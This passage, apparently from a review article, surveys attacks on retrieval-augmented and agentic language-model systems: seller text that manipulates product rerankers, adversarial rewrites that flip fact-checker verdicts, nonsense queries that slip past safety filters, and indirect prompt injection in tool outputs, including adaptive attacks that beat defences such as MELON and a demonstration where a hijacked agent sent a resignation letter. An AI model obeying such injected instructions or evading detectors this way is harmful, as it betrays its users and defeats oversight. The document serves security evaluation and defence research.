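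With one of these models as the reranker, the override might have succeeded much more often. The edited product would still have had to be retrieved first, and BM25 returned only 50.5% of the edited products and the dense retriever 68.0%. Yin and colleagues didn't compare models, because each one ranks the products differently, so the products in sixth and tenth place, and therefore the targets, would have changed too.

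A different kind of reranker could also change which attacks succeed. Nimase and colleagues included a cross-encoder, a model that scores each product separately against the query and doesn't follow instructions. SRP had little effect on any of the language models they tested but gained 0.115 on the cross-encoder, possibly because SRP's strings repeat words for the product. Adding quotations to a description helped with every language model but hurt with the cross-encoder.

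Evidence on newer commercial models comes from tests with frozen contexts. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) captured real web pages and edited one page at a time, keeping the same sources in the same order so that any change in the answer had to come from the edit. On Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, 62 of 124 attempts moved the chosen business to first place within 20 revisions. Plain claims about rankings and ready-made lists generally worked better than instructions. Caville and colleagues left open whether the edited pages would get through a live search.

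All the end-to-end results come from Amazon products, represented only by their titles and bullet points. A real shop might also use ratings, reviews and sales figures, which a seller can't easily fake. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that attacks may succeed less often against such a shop than in their tests, and that results could differ in areas such as health and finance.

### A detector trained on the attacks it was tested on

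Yin and colleagues also tested three existing detectors, none of which recognised more than a few of the attacks. Prompt Guard 2, a small model from Meta, raised the fewest false alarms. It caught nearly all of the instruction overrides but almost none of the CORE texts, which contain no obvious injection.

They then fine-tuned Prompt Guard on attacked and clean product descriptions from 104 queries. On new queries, with equal numbers of attacked and clean descriptions, its F1 score averaged 96.9%. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. When only about one description in ten carried an attack, the score fell to 81.2%, and 29% of alarms were false.

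Real shops probably have a much lower share of manipulated products than the balanced test did, which would make false alarms a bigger problem. In that test, the detector flagged roughly 3% of clean descriptions. At that rate, if one product in a thousand were manipulated, it would flag about 28 clean products for every manipulated one.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the surviving attacks are easy to detect, but they trained and tested the detector on the same seven attacks, changing only the queries and products. The detector may have learned to recognize the fixed override text and CORE's template, both of which an attacker could change. The researchers did not test it on unfamiliar types of attack, or against an attacker who knew about the detector and revised the text to avoid it.

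*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector that is less tied to a template. A language model judges how strongly each description relies on persuasion, such as running down named competitors. The detector caught 89.6% of CORE-reason texts and 96.2% of CORE-review texts while flagging 1.2% of honest ones. But it caught only 0.8% of texts that list every conceivable user and situation, and these texts improved the product's rank for 17.5% of queries. They could also make the product more likely to be retrieved, since they contain many words that customers might search for.

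Yu and colleagues assumed that the attacker didn't know about the detector, and left a full adaptive test to future work. As a first step towards that test, they shortened the CORE texts to the length of an honest description. This cut the share of attacked products reaching the top three from 51% to 17.5–19%, and the detector, at its normal setting, lowered it only to 15–19%. The attacker lost most of the benefit by avoiding detection this way, but might lose less by optimising short texts from the start.

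Changing the model that writes an attack can make the attack harder to detect, even if the change has nothing to do with the detector. Nimase and colleagues set a language-model judge to flag 6% of honest descriptions. It caught 60% of TAP's texts when Llama 3.1 8B wrote them but only 22% when Qwen2.5 14B did, although the two sets promoted products equally well. The researchers warn that even these detection rates may be too optimistic, because none of their attackers had access to the judge.

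## User queries that change the evidence retrieved

A seller can influence only the documents, but a user who rewords a query changes both the question and the evidence retrieved for it. These two changes can reinforce each other or cancel out.

Suppose a user gives an automated fact-checker the false claim that a city closed half its libraries last year. The system searches for those words, finds a council report and answers "false". The user then rewords the claim in vague, official language. This could flip the verdict by making the search return opinion pieces about library cuts instead of the report, or by giving the model a less definite claim to compare with the evidence.

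### Ten attempts per claim

Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, automated this attack against four fact-checking systems. The attacker knows whether a claim is true and wants the opposite verdict. After each attempt the attacker learns only whether the system called the claim true or false, and gets ten attempts per claim. The attack runs in a loop:

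1. GPT-4o rewrites the claim, following a set of instructions.
2. Two similarity scores and a separate GPT-4o check test whether the rewrite still makes the same assertion. GPT-4o mini checks that it reads naturally.
3. The fact-checker gives its verdict.
4. If the rewrite failed a check or the verdict was still correct, another GPT-4o agent reads the record of earlier attempts and revises the instructions for the next one.

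The claims were 500 political statements that the website PolitiFact had already rated. Two of the targets, Verifact and ICL, search Google and have a language model judge the results. Perplexity's model searches the web in real time. ClaimBuster, an older system, uses static lexical retrieval, which looks for evidence by matching words.

| System | Correct before the attack | Attack success, fixed instructions | Attack success, revised instructions | Attack success with the defence |
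|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.20% | 14.55% | 19.95% | 10.43% |
| ICL | 71.20% | 20.11% | 30.35% | 10.57% |
| Verifact | 82.40% | 35.92% | 40.34% | 20.77% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.00% | 95.02% | 97.02% | 58.28% |

The success rates appear to cover only claims that the system had judged correctly before the attack. One older attack scored 0.23% against Perplexity, which is one of the 431 claims Perplexity had judged correctly. Excluding the other claims matters most for ICL, which got 28.8% of the unaltered claims wrong, almost as high as the attack's success rate.

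The 97.02% against ClaimBuster needs a different caution, because Bethany and colleagues counted a reply of "not enough info" as an error, and ClaimBuster often gave that reply to reworded claims. The rewrites stopped it from finding a match and seldom had to make it give the opposite verdict. Preventing a match still helps someone who wants a false claim to escape the label "false".

Older attacks that change single words or characters succeeded at most 3.90% of the time on the three modern systems. These attacks need probabilities that the systems don't reveal, so Bethany and colleagues tuned them on a substitute model. But both versions of the new attack tested their rewrites on the real system, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of rewriting whole sentences from that of direct access.

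Some verdicts might also have flipped without any rewriting, because language models and live searches both vary from run to run. If an unaltered claim had a 2% chance of a wrong verdict each time, ten submissions would produce at least one wrong verdict 18% of the time, close to the rate against Perplexity. Bethany and colleagues do not report resubmitting the unaltered claims as a control, and their rates come from a single run of the experiment.

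They associate resistance to the attack with live search, close integration of retrieval and judgement, and high accuracy on ordinary claims. But comparing four systems that differ in many ways can't establish which of these matters, and Verifact was easier to fool than ICL even though it was more accurate before the attack.

### What the successful rewrites had in common

Bethany and colleagues found four patterns in the rewrites that worked, and suggested which part of the system each one affects:

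- **Hedging.** Words such as "might" and "reportedly" became more common, which may make a claim harder to match with definite evidence.
- **Length.** The average claim grew from 103 characters to between 132 and 159, which may bury the main assertion in the search query.
- **Complexity.** The text went from roughly an eighth-grade to a college reading level, which may make it harder for the model to compare the claim with plainly written evidence.
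- **Sentence structure.** The rewrites rearranged the grammar as well as the vocabulary, which may disrupt retrieval that depends on familiar wording.

They acknowledge that these links to particular stages are only correlations. The analysis also compares successful rewrites with the original claims but leaves out failed rewrites, which GPT-4o may also have made longer and more formal.

Hedging can also change what would make a claim true. If newspapers reported the library closures, "the city reportedly closed half its libraries" is true even if every library stayed open. Some attacks counted as successes may therefore have produced correct verdicts on altered claims. Human annotators helped set the similarity score thresholds, but they didn't rate the successful attacks.

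The defence, which follows from these patterns, uses GPT-4o to rewrite each incoming claim in plain language before the fact-checker processes it. On ICL, this cut the attack's success rate from 30.35% to 10.57%, the largest relative reduction (65.18%). It helped ClaimBuster least, perhaps because a simplified claim can still lack the words ClaimBuster's retrieval needs.

The researchers seem to have tested the simplifier on rewrites that the attacker had tuned against the undefended systems. An adaptive attacker would use the ten attempts against the fact-checker with the simplifier in place. The researchers also don't report accuracy on ordinary claims after simplification, which could remove an important qualification.

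### Harmless documents can weaken a refusal

Retrieval can also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs that BM25 had retrieved from Wikipedia. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without the paragraphs and 9.2% with them.

Dangerous material in Wikipedia explains little of the rise in unsafe answers when models retrieve documents. Two automated judges found nothing harmful in 94.7% of the sets of retrieved paragraphs, yet Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time with these harmless sets. GPT-4o's rate rose from 3.6% without documents to 11.4% with harmless ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. One model used a passage about police GPS trackers to give advice on evading pursuit. Models also added dangerous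 details from their training, even when instructed to use only the documents.

An and colleagues suspect that safety training doesn't carry over well to summarising sources. However, their prompts with and without documents also had different instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the documents.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) controlled the documents more closely. It gave five open-weight models 346 harmful questions with no documents, with documents that included the answer, with documents on the same subject that lacked the answer, or with unrelated harmless documents. Every model gave unsafe answers most often when the documents included the answer. Documents on the same subject that lacked the answer made Qwen 2.5 7B clearly less safe and Phi-4 slightly less safe, but the other three models gave unsafe answers at rates near or below their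 usual ones.

All five models gave the fewest unsafe answers when given unrelated documents, so longer context alone doesn't seem to weaken refusals. But many of the refusals with unrelated documents were for a different reason. Without documents, Phi-4 declined one question about causing fatal car accidents because the request was harmful, whereas with documents about gardening, it declined because they didn't contain the answer. A tester who counts both replies as safe may be measuring poor retrieval, which a better-worded query could fix.

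An and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could tune a harmful query against a system that uses retrieval. They used two gradient-based methods, GCG and AutoDAN, to add a suffix to questions that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B had refused. Suffixes tuned without documents mostly failed on Llama once documents were present. They then retrieved five documents with the original question, kept those documents fixed in the context, and tuned the suffix to work alongside them. These suffixes succeeded often with the fixed documents but less often in the running system, because adding the suffix to the question changed which documents the system retrieved.

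There are three suggested remedies. The attacker could repeat the retrieval after every step, though this is slow and might never converge. The attacker could also penalise suffixes that change the retrieved documents, or tune one suffix to work with many sets of documents. Tuning over many sets resembles expectation over transformation (EOT) and has the same gap, because the suffix itself makes some sets more likely to be retrieved.

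### Changing the query but keeping the results

An attacker can also change a query completely and still retrieve much the same results. *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2026) describes an attack that replaces a meaningful query with visible nonsense that has a similar embedding. The attacker needs access to the embedding model but never sees the rankings, and never sees or changes the document collection. On SciFact, a collection of scientific documents, the nonsense retrieved the same top document as the original query 53–64% of the time, depending on the embedding model.

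Geometry explains part of this. If the two query vectors have length 1 and cosine similarity c, the distance between them is

ε = √(2 − 2c)

No document's score can change by more than ε if its vector also has length 1. The top document is therefore guaranteed to stay first if its lead over the runner-up exceeds 2ε. With one of the embedding models, the average similarity on SciFact was about 0.83, which gives an ε of 0.59 and requires a lead of nearly 1.2. Leads that large are very unlikely, so the guarantee can't explain most of the measured result. The scores of competing documents probably tend to rise or fall together, which keeps their order the same.

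Nonsense queries are dangerous because a safety filter checks a query's words, while the retriever uses only its vector. In the text-retrieval tests, filters blocked most of the original harmful queries but let most of the nonsense versions through. A detector trained to recognise gibberish rejected all the nonsense text but also flagged 1.0–4.4% of the natural queries. The attack was also weaker when a reranker compared the query with each document directly, and it transferred poorly between embedding models.

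A generator that reads the query alongside the documents would receive nonsense as its question. In their test of a longer pipeline, Gupta and colleagues avoided this by giving the final model only the retrieved image and a fixed request to describe it. The attack therefore suits systems that pass on search results without the original query. Testers also can't judge from a query's wording alone whether it has changed the evidence.

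### Queries that lead to harmful web pages

When a system searches the open web, a user may be able to get harmful material into its answer without altering any document. Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Goes Wrong*, looked for innocuous-seeming queries that made four commercial models from OpenAI and Google cite harmful pages. A language model wrote the queries using sensitive keywords, exaggerated premises or role play. If the cited pages were harmless, a judge model suggested changes to the query, for up to ten rounds.

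Ou and colleagues' method found a harmful answer or source for 80.5% of 1,500 queries, compared with 11.6% for the best of four existing methods. Those four were at a disadvantage because they were designed to make a model write something harmful. In 74.7% of the cases where Ou and colleagues detected a risk, the answer was harmless and only a cited page was flagged, so a test that scored the answer alone would have missed these cases.

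Live search results make such experiments hard to repeat because pages and rankings change. When a revised query leads to a harmful page, the cause may be the new wording or a change in the search results since the last attempt. Ou and colleagues ran each query three times to get more stable results. Repeated runs close together can reveal short-term randomness, but they reveal little about what the same query will return a month later.

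A tester can partly control for this by alternating the old and new queries within a short period and saving every page with its position and the time. Replaying saved pages, as Caville and colleagues did with business recommendations, makes later comparisons repeatable but leaves out the live search.

Scoring is difficult too. Ou and colleagues counted a risk whenever either of two automated detectors flagged the content. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages and the errors are independent, an answer that cites five harmless pages has nearly a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. A detector might also flag a page that discusses self-harm in order to help its readers. Running ordinary questions on the same subjects would show how often the detectors flag a risk without any attack.

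### Swapping the query and the evidence

When a rewrite fails, a tester without retrieval logs can't tell why. The new wording may have retrieved the same sound evidence, in which case the attacker should work on retrieval. Or it may have retrieved worse evidence and the model still reached the right answer, in which case the attacker should work on the model. In the attack on fact-checkers, the instructions had to be revised without this information.

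General experience with rewording can't replace the logs, because the effects of rewording vary with the type of question. Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, added typos, redundant details, ambiguity or a formal tone to ordinary questions. They tested the retriever and generator separately and then together. In one pipeline answering questions from Natural Questions, changes in final accuracy correlated more strongly with changes in retrieval than with changes in the generator's performance, for every kind of rewording. On biomedical questions, the same pipeline showed this pattern only for typos, and the generator's performance with the correct documents was the better predictor for the other kinds of rewording. None of the correlations exceeded 0.40, so even the better predictor left most of the variation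 unexplained.

A swap test measures the two effects directly. The tester runs the original query and its rewrite and saves the evidence each retrieves. The tester then gives the generator all four combinations of query and evidence, keeping the instructions and context format the same. The table uses invented results to show the share of false claims that a fact-checker labels true.

| | Evidence retrieved by the original | Evidence retrieved by the rewrite |
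|---|---|---|
| Original claim | 5% | 25% |
| Rewritten claim | 10% | 40% |

Changing only the evidence adds 20 percentage points, and changing only the wording adds 5. Changing both adds 35, so 10 of those points appear only when the two changes are combined. The developer of this system should start with retrieval. If the two single-change results were reversed, making the retriever more stable would help much less.

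The swap can also expose a weakness that a failed attack hides. A rewritten query might fool the model when paired with the old evidence, but retrieve a document that corrects the mistake. The end-to-end test would record a failed attack, although the same wording could succeed if that document were removed from the collection.

An and colleagues in effect ran half of this test when they tried their suffixes with the frozen documents and then with newly retrieved ones. They had tuned the suffixes on the frozen documents, so some of the drop may be overfitting. Pairing the original question with the new documents would have shown whether those documents made the model more or less likely to answer.

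Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe a related benchmark in *RARE*. They varied the query while holding the correct document fixed, varied the document while holding the query fixed, and then tried all combinations. GPT-4.1 scored 0.645 when only the query changed and 0.438 when only the document changed. Some altered documents no longer contained the answer, so the scores don't show that evidence matters more in general. Zeng and colleagues also altered the documents independently of the query, whereas a swap test uses the documents that each wording retrieves.

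To run the test, a developer needs to log both the search text and the retrieved documents, since many systems rewrite the user's query before searching. If the model's answers vary, each combination of query and evidence needs several runs. Outside testers of a commercial search product usually can't insert saved evidence, and the citations may omit pages the model read. In an agent that searches repeatedly, each result can influence the next query, so the evidence has to be swapped at a particular step.

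## Instructions hidden in the tool outputs of agents

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls a tool, reads the output, decides what to call next, and continues until it considers the task finished. If cₜ is the context at step t, one turn of the loop is

aₜ = G(cₜ),  oₜ = T(aₜ, sₜ),  cₜ₊₁ = cₜ ‖ aₜ ‖ oₜ

Here aₜ is the model's action, T is the software that runs the tool, oₜ is the tool's output, and sₜ is the state of whatever the tool works on, such as an inbox or a bank account. An attacker who writes an email or a web page controls part of one output. That text can change the agent's next call, which changes the next output, and so on until the task ends.

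Suppose a user asks an office assistant to arrange dinner with a supplier. The assistant opens the supplier's latest email, which contains a payload telling it to forward last month's invoices. To obey, it has to search for the invoices, open the right files and send them. If the search returns forty files, the assistant may give up and go back to arranging the dinner. With a slightly different payload, it might have searched a narrower range of dates, found three files and sent them.

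The tester may see only the final reply, which says that dinner is on Thursday. The assistant would give the same reply if it had never opened the email, if it had read the payload and ignored it, or if it had tried to follow the payload and failed at the search. In the last case the attacker is close to success, but the tester cannot tell that from the reply.

An attacker with the model's weights can use gradients to compute how a change in the payload's wording affects the agent's first tool call after reading it. But the model writes that call as text and ordinary software runs it, so gradients can't be carried through to the next tool output.

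### AgentDojo

Much of the research on these attacks uses *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an environment built to study them. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each has its own data and tools (74 tools in all), and the agent has to work out which tools to call. Some tasks need as many as 18 calls.

The benchmark has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9, or 629 test cases. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 test cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

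AgentDojo puts the payload in places where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. It also lists the correct tool calls for each user task, so a tester can choose a place that the agent will read. The agent's loop runs in full, but the test largely assumes that the payload reaches the context. AgentDojo therefore lies between a frozen-context test and an end-to-end test.

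Ordinary code checks whether an attack succeeded by inspecting the environment afterwards, for example to see if money left an account. Some earlier benchmarks used a language model to simulate the tools and judge the outcome. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this because a payload that can hijack the agent might also hijack the simulator or the judge.

An attack can also fail because the agent isn't competent enough to carry it out. AgentDojo checks for this by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. In the first experiments, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker models often accepted the injected task but failed to complete it.

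Those experiments used the same generic attack on every model, which told the agent to complete the attacker's task before the user's. It succeeded in less than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and in 8% after the researchers added a detector. Debenedetti and colleagues did not present these results as a measure of security. They pointed out that a defence against any particular attack is very easy to build, and designed AgentDojo so that others could add attacks tuned to each new defence. Many developers of defences, however, ran only the attacks that came with AgentDojo.

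### Gradient attacks on the first step

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tuned an attack to each of eight defences. The tests used InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark in which the tester gives the agent a tool output that already contains the attack and examines only the agent's next one or two actions. The agents ran on two small open-weight models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the attacker had white-box access to the agent and the defence.

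The attacker adds a string S to the malicious instruction I and uses GCG, the token search that Joint-GCG extended, to solve

maximise over S:  log P(target | user's request, I ‖ S)

The attacker optimises a string to make the agent begin a call to the tool that the attacker wants it to use. If a detector screens the text, the attacker adds a second term to the objective for the probability that the detector classifies the text as harmless. If the defence paraphrases incoming text, the attacker optimises two strings, one that makes the agent follow the injected instruction and another that makes the paraphraser reproduce the first string intact. For a filter that rejects improbable text, Zhan and colleagues switched to AutoDAN, which builds a more readable string one token at a time.

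Every adaptive attack succeeded in more than half of the 100 cases drawn from the benchmark's 1,054. Without a defence, the original attacks succeeded 56% of the time on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. One fine-tuned detector caught 61% of the original attacks but only 1% of the adapted ones on Vicuna and 10% on Llama. Adaptation was essential in some cases. When the Llama agent used paraphrasing, a string optimised without the paraphraser succeeded 8% of the time, while one optimised with it succeeded 54% of the time.

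Half of the cases required two actions, first fetching private data and then sending it to the attacker. The table gives the averages across defences for the Vicuna agent.

| | Fetches the data | Sends it, once fetched | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 48% | 64% | 33% |
| Adaptive attack | 90% | 75% | 68% |

Most of the gain comes from the first action, because the attacker optimised the string only for that action. The text the agent reads before its second action doesn't exist until the first tool has run. Zhan and colleagues name this as a limitation of their attack. They also didn't test combinations of defences, or whether the defences interfered with ordinary tasks.

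### Propose, score, select, update

Seven months later, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested larger models with a wider range of attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, chose 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. They describe every adaptive attack as a loop of four steps:

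1. Propose one or more candidate texts.
2. Score them by running them against the defended system.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the method of proposing new candidates, and repeat.

They built four versions of this loop.

| Version | Source of new candidates | What changes between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | GCG's token swaps | The text |
| Reinforcement learning | A language model | The language model's weights |
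| Search | A language model that reads earlier attempts and their scores | The pool of earlier attempts |
| Human | People in a competition | Their ideas about what works |

The scoring step matters most in an agent. If the attacker learns only whether an attack succeeded, the search is little better than guessing until the first success, because all failures look alike. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a second language model read the target's output and grade each attempt from 1 to 10. An agent that began to obey and then stopped could score higher than one that ignored the payload, so the attacker could tell which attempts to build on before any had succeeded.

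Attackers can also exploit a flawed score. Against StruQ, a defence that trains the model to separate instructions from data, the reinforcement-learning attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times, without achieving anything useful. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all successful attacks by hand.

One paper rates gradients as the least reliable of the automated methods for attacking language models, because a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour in ways the gradient doesn't predict. In its original form, the gradient-based attack GCG uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to optimise a suffix of 20 tokens. The paper's search attack used at most 800 queries per case, and it works on models whose weights are secret.

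However, Nasr and colleagues tested their gradient attack on only one of the 12 defences, a jailbreak defence called RPO. It succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for their reinforcement learning attack. Their low opinion of gradient attacks is therefore based mainly on earlier research. Zhan and colleagues attacked small models with known weights and needed to control only one action, so their results are compatible with that opinion.

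### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

Nasr and colleagues ran the search attack on 80 AgentDojo cases. The table shows some of the results for two models and the share of ordinary user tasks each agent completed. The fixed attack is one of those supplied with AgentDojo.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search |
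|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 76% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 75% | 0% | 69% |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 77% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 54% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 66% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching are defences that change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after the tool output. Nasr and colleagues report that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, while their search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% figure comes from Spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, a Llama model that its developers had already trained to resist injection. The search attack succeeded against that combination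 in 99% of cases.

GPT-5 Mini is an exception to the 95% figure. Spotlighting may have given this model some protection, since it cut the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues note that results varied a lot between runs and believe that several parallel runs per case would have raised the rate, but they didn't test this.

The GPT-5 Mini results also show how a fixed attack can make a defence look more effective than it is. The attack never succeeded on this model, even with no defence, so a developer who added any of these defences and ran only the fixed attack would have recorded a perfect score that had nothing to do with the defence.

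Many of the successful texts presented the attacker's action as a step the agent had to complete before finishing the user's task. This gets around sandwiching because repeating the user's request gives the agent no reason to refuse an action that seems to serve that request.

MELON required a more specific adaptation. It runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, MELON flags the outputs as containing an injection. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker had no information about MELON. When given a full description of the defence, the attacker found texts that told the agent to act only if it wasn't summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

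The detector PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Some of that resistance may come from blocking harmless text along with attacks, and it's unclear how much would remain if PIGuard raised fewer false alarms.

Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads untrusted data, because in most of these cases the attack could not have worked.

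### People against the search attack

In the human version of the loop, more than 500 people competed online for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. Participants wrote the text that would appear in a tool output, then watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran. Shorter attacks earned more points. Every challenge was beaten by at least one participant.

Competition participants and the search attack were both tested on 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. At least one participant succeeded on each, while the search attack succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the participants, because a success by any of them counted, while the search attack had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

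Only 0.2–0.3% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with sandwiching. This shows that the defence can fail, but a single outsider might have needed hundreds of tries. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 44% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 29% without it. These rates don't isolate the effect of a defence, because participants chose which challenges to work on and how often to submit.

Nasr and colleagues stress that participants succeeded with limited information. Participants did not know whether a defence was in place, but they could see the agent's intermediate steps, which is a large advantage. Someone who sends a malicious email to a stranger's assistant normally sees nothing the assistant does.

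### How developers test their agents

Developers have begun to automate the same loop. Nasr and colleagues cite Google's 2025 report on defending Gemini as an example of search in which a language model suggests the candidates.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. According to ITPro, the company trained the attacker end to end on its own successes and failures, and then trains new versions of the agent against the attacks that still work. Zhan and colleagues' attacker could optimise only the agent's first action, a limit that training on the outcome of a whole run avoids. OpenAI says its attacker can steer an agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, described in eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*,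 the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Anthropic publishes success rates by number of attempts. The most detailed recent figures are in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, although the company released Fable 5.2 in November. For earlier models, the table below also draws on The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and two VentureBeat articles, one on Opus 4.6 and one on Opus 4.8. Gray Swan is a security company that runs public attack competitions. The figures don't include Anthropic's additional safeguards against injection, though the Opus 4.5 figures may include them.

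| Model | Test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark, earlier version | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent that operates a computer screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding agent, adaptive attacker | 7.03% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, September 2026 | 0.4% | 3.6% after 10, 4.8% after 15 |
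| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark, September 2026 | 0.1% | 0.7% after 10, 1.0% after 15 |

How often these attacks succeed depends heavily on what the agent is doing. All 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but when the same model operated a screen, the attack success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Fable 5.1 was also most vulnerable when operating a screen, with a success rate of 4.1% after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use.

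The 1.0% for Fable 5.1 measures resistance to known attacks. The benchmark replays 1,804 texts that people wrote for other models in Gray Swan's competitions, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on several models. Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitions had not targeted, because targeted models tend to do worse on attacks tailored to them. Excluding those models is reasonable, but the same tendency suggests that people who tailored attacks to Fable 5.1 would succeed more often than the benchmark indicates.

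Fable 5.1's safety classifiers routed the request to the older Opus 4.8 in 23% of the benchmark's runs. Anthropic counted one successful attack in those 1,653 runs and four in the 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The improvement over Opus 5 is probably real, since the same attacks succeeded several times as often on that model, but five successes are too few to establish small differences.

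Even figures for one model can differ between versions of the benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. The September system card gives 4.8%, measured after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software. This is stronger evidence of robustness if the attacks were tuned to Opus 5. In the corresponding test of Fable 5.1, the attacks came from work on an earlier model, Opus 4.7.

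An attack success rate can also be measured per attempt or per environment. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment and reported that 1.4% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded with its improved safeguards, compared with 8.0% without safeguards. The share of environments where at least one attempt succeeded could be much higher.

According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust to indirect injection and 99.99% robust to direct injection. The gap suggests that hostile text in tool outputs is still harder to defend against. But we can't compare the 97.13% with Anthropic's figures without knowing how strong the attacks were and how many attempts each figure represents.

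### How large a budget the attacker should have

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker in their tests more knowledge and computing power than critics might consider realistic. They wanted to find out whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, because otherwise a defence might look strong only because the tester ran out of money. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as with encryption, where an attack would need more than current technology can supply. But they don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day.

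This answer is convincing as far as computing power is concerned, and their results strengthen it. Across the models and defences they tested on AgentDojo, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, which takes very little computing power. These medians exclude cases where the attack never succeeded, so they understate the effort needed against the stronger combinations of model and defence.

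A more serious difference between tests and real attacks is how much feedback the attacker gets. Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately permissive, because the attacker optimises on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how the target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. However, an attacker can often subscribe to the same commercial agent, refine the attack on it and send the victim only the finished text. These trials will be a less accurate guide to the real attack if the victim's agent has different tools or data.

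An attacker can also send the same email to a thousand inboxes, as Anthropic points out, instead of trying repeatedly against one person. If the attack works 0.1% of the time, on average one of the thousand agents will follow the hidden instructions. A mail filter might detect a thousand identical messages, so the sender would have to vary them.

A developer choosing between two defences needs to know how hard each one is to break, and testing only whether an attack exists will often give the same result for both. Reporting attack success at several budgets, as Anthropic does, is more useful, provided that the attacker at each budget is strong.

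### Simulated tools and real ones

AgentDojo's simulated offices and banks are simpler than real ones. Real inboxes have spam filters, real banks may ask a person to confirm a payment, and a real agent may never open the attacker's email, so attacks could be rarer in practice than in the tests. Nasr and colleagues dropped the banking tasks because they considered them less realistic.

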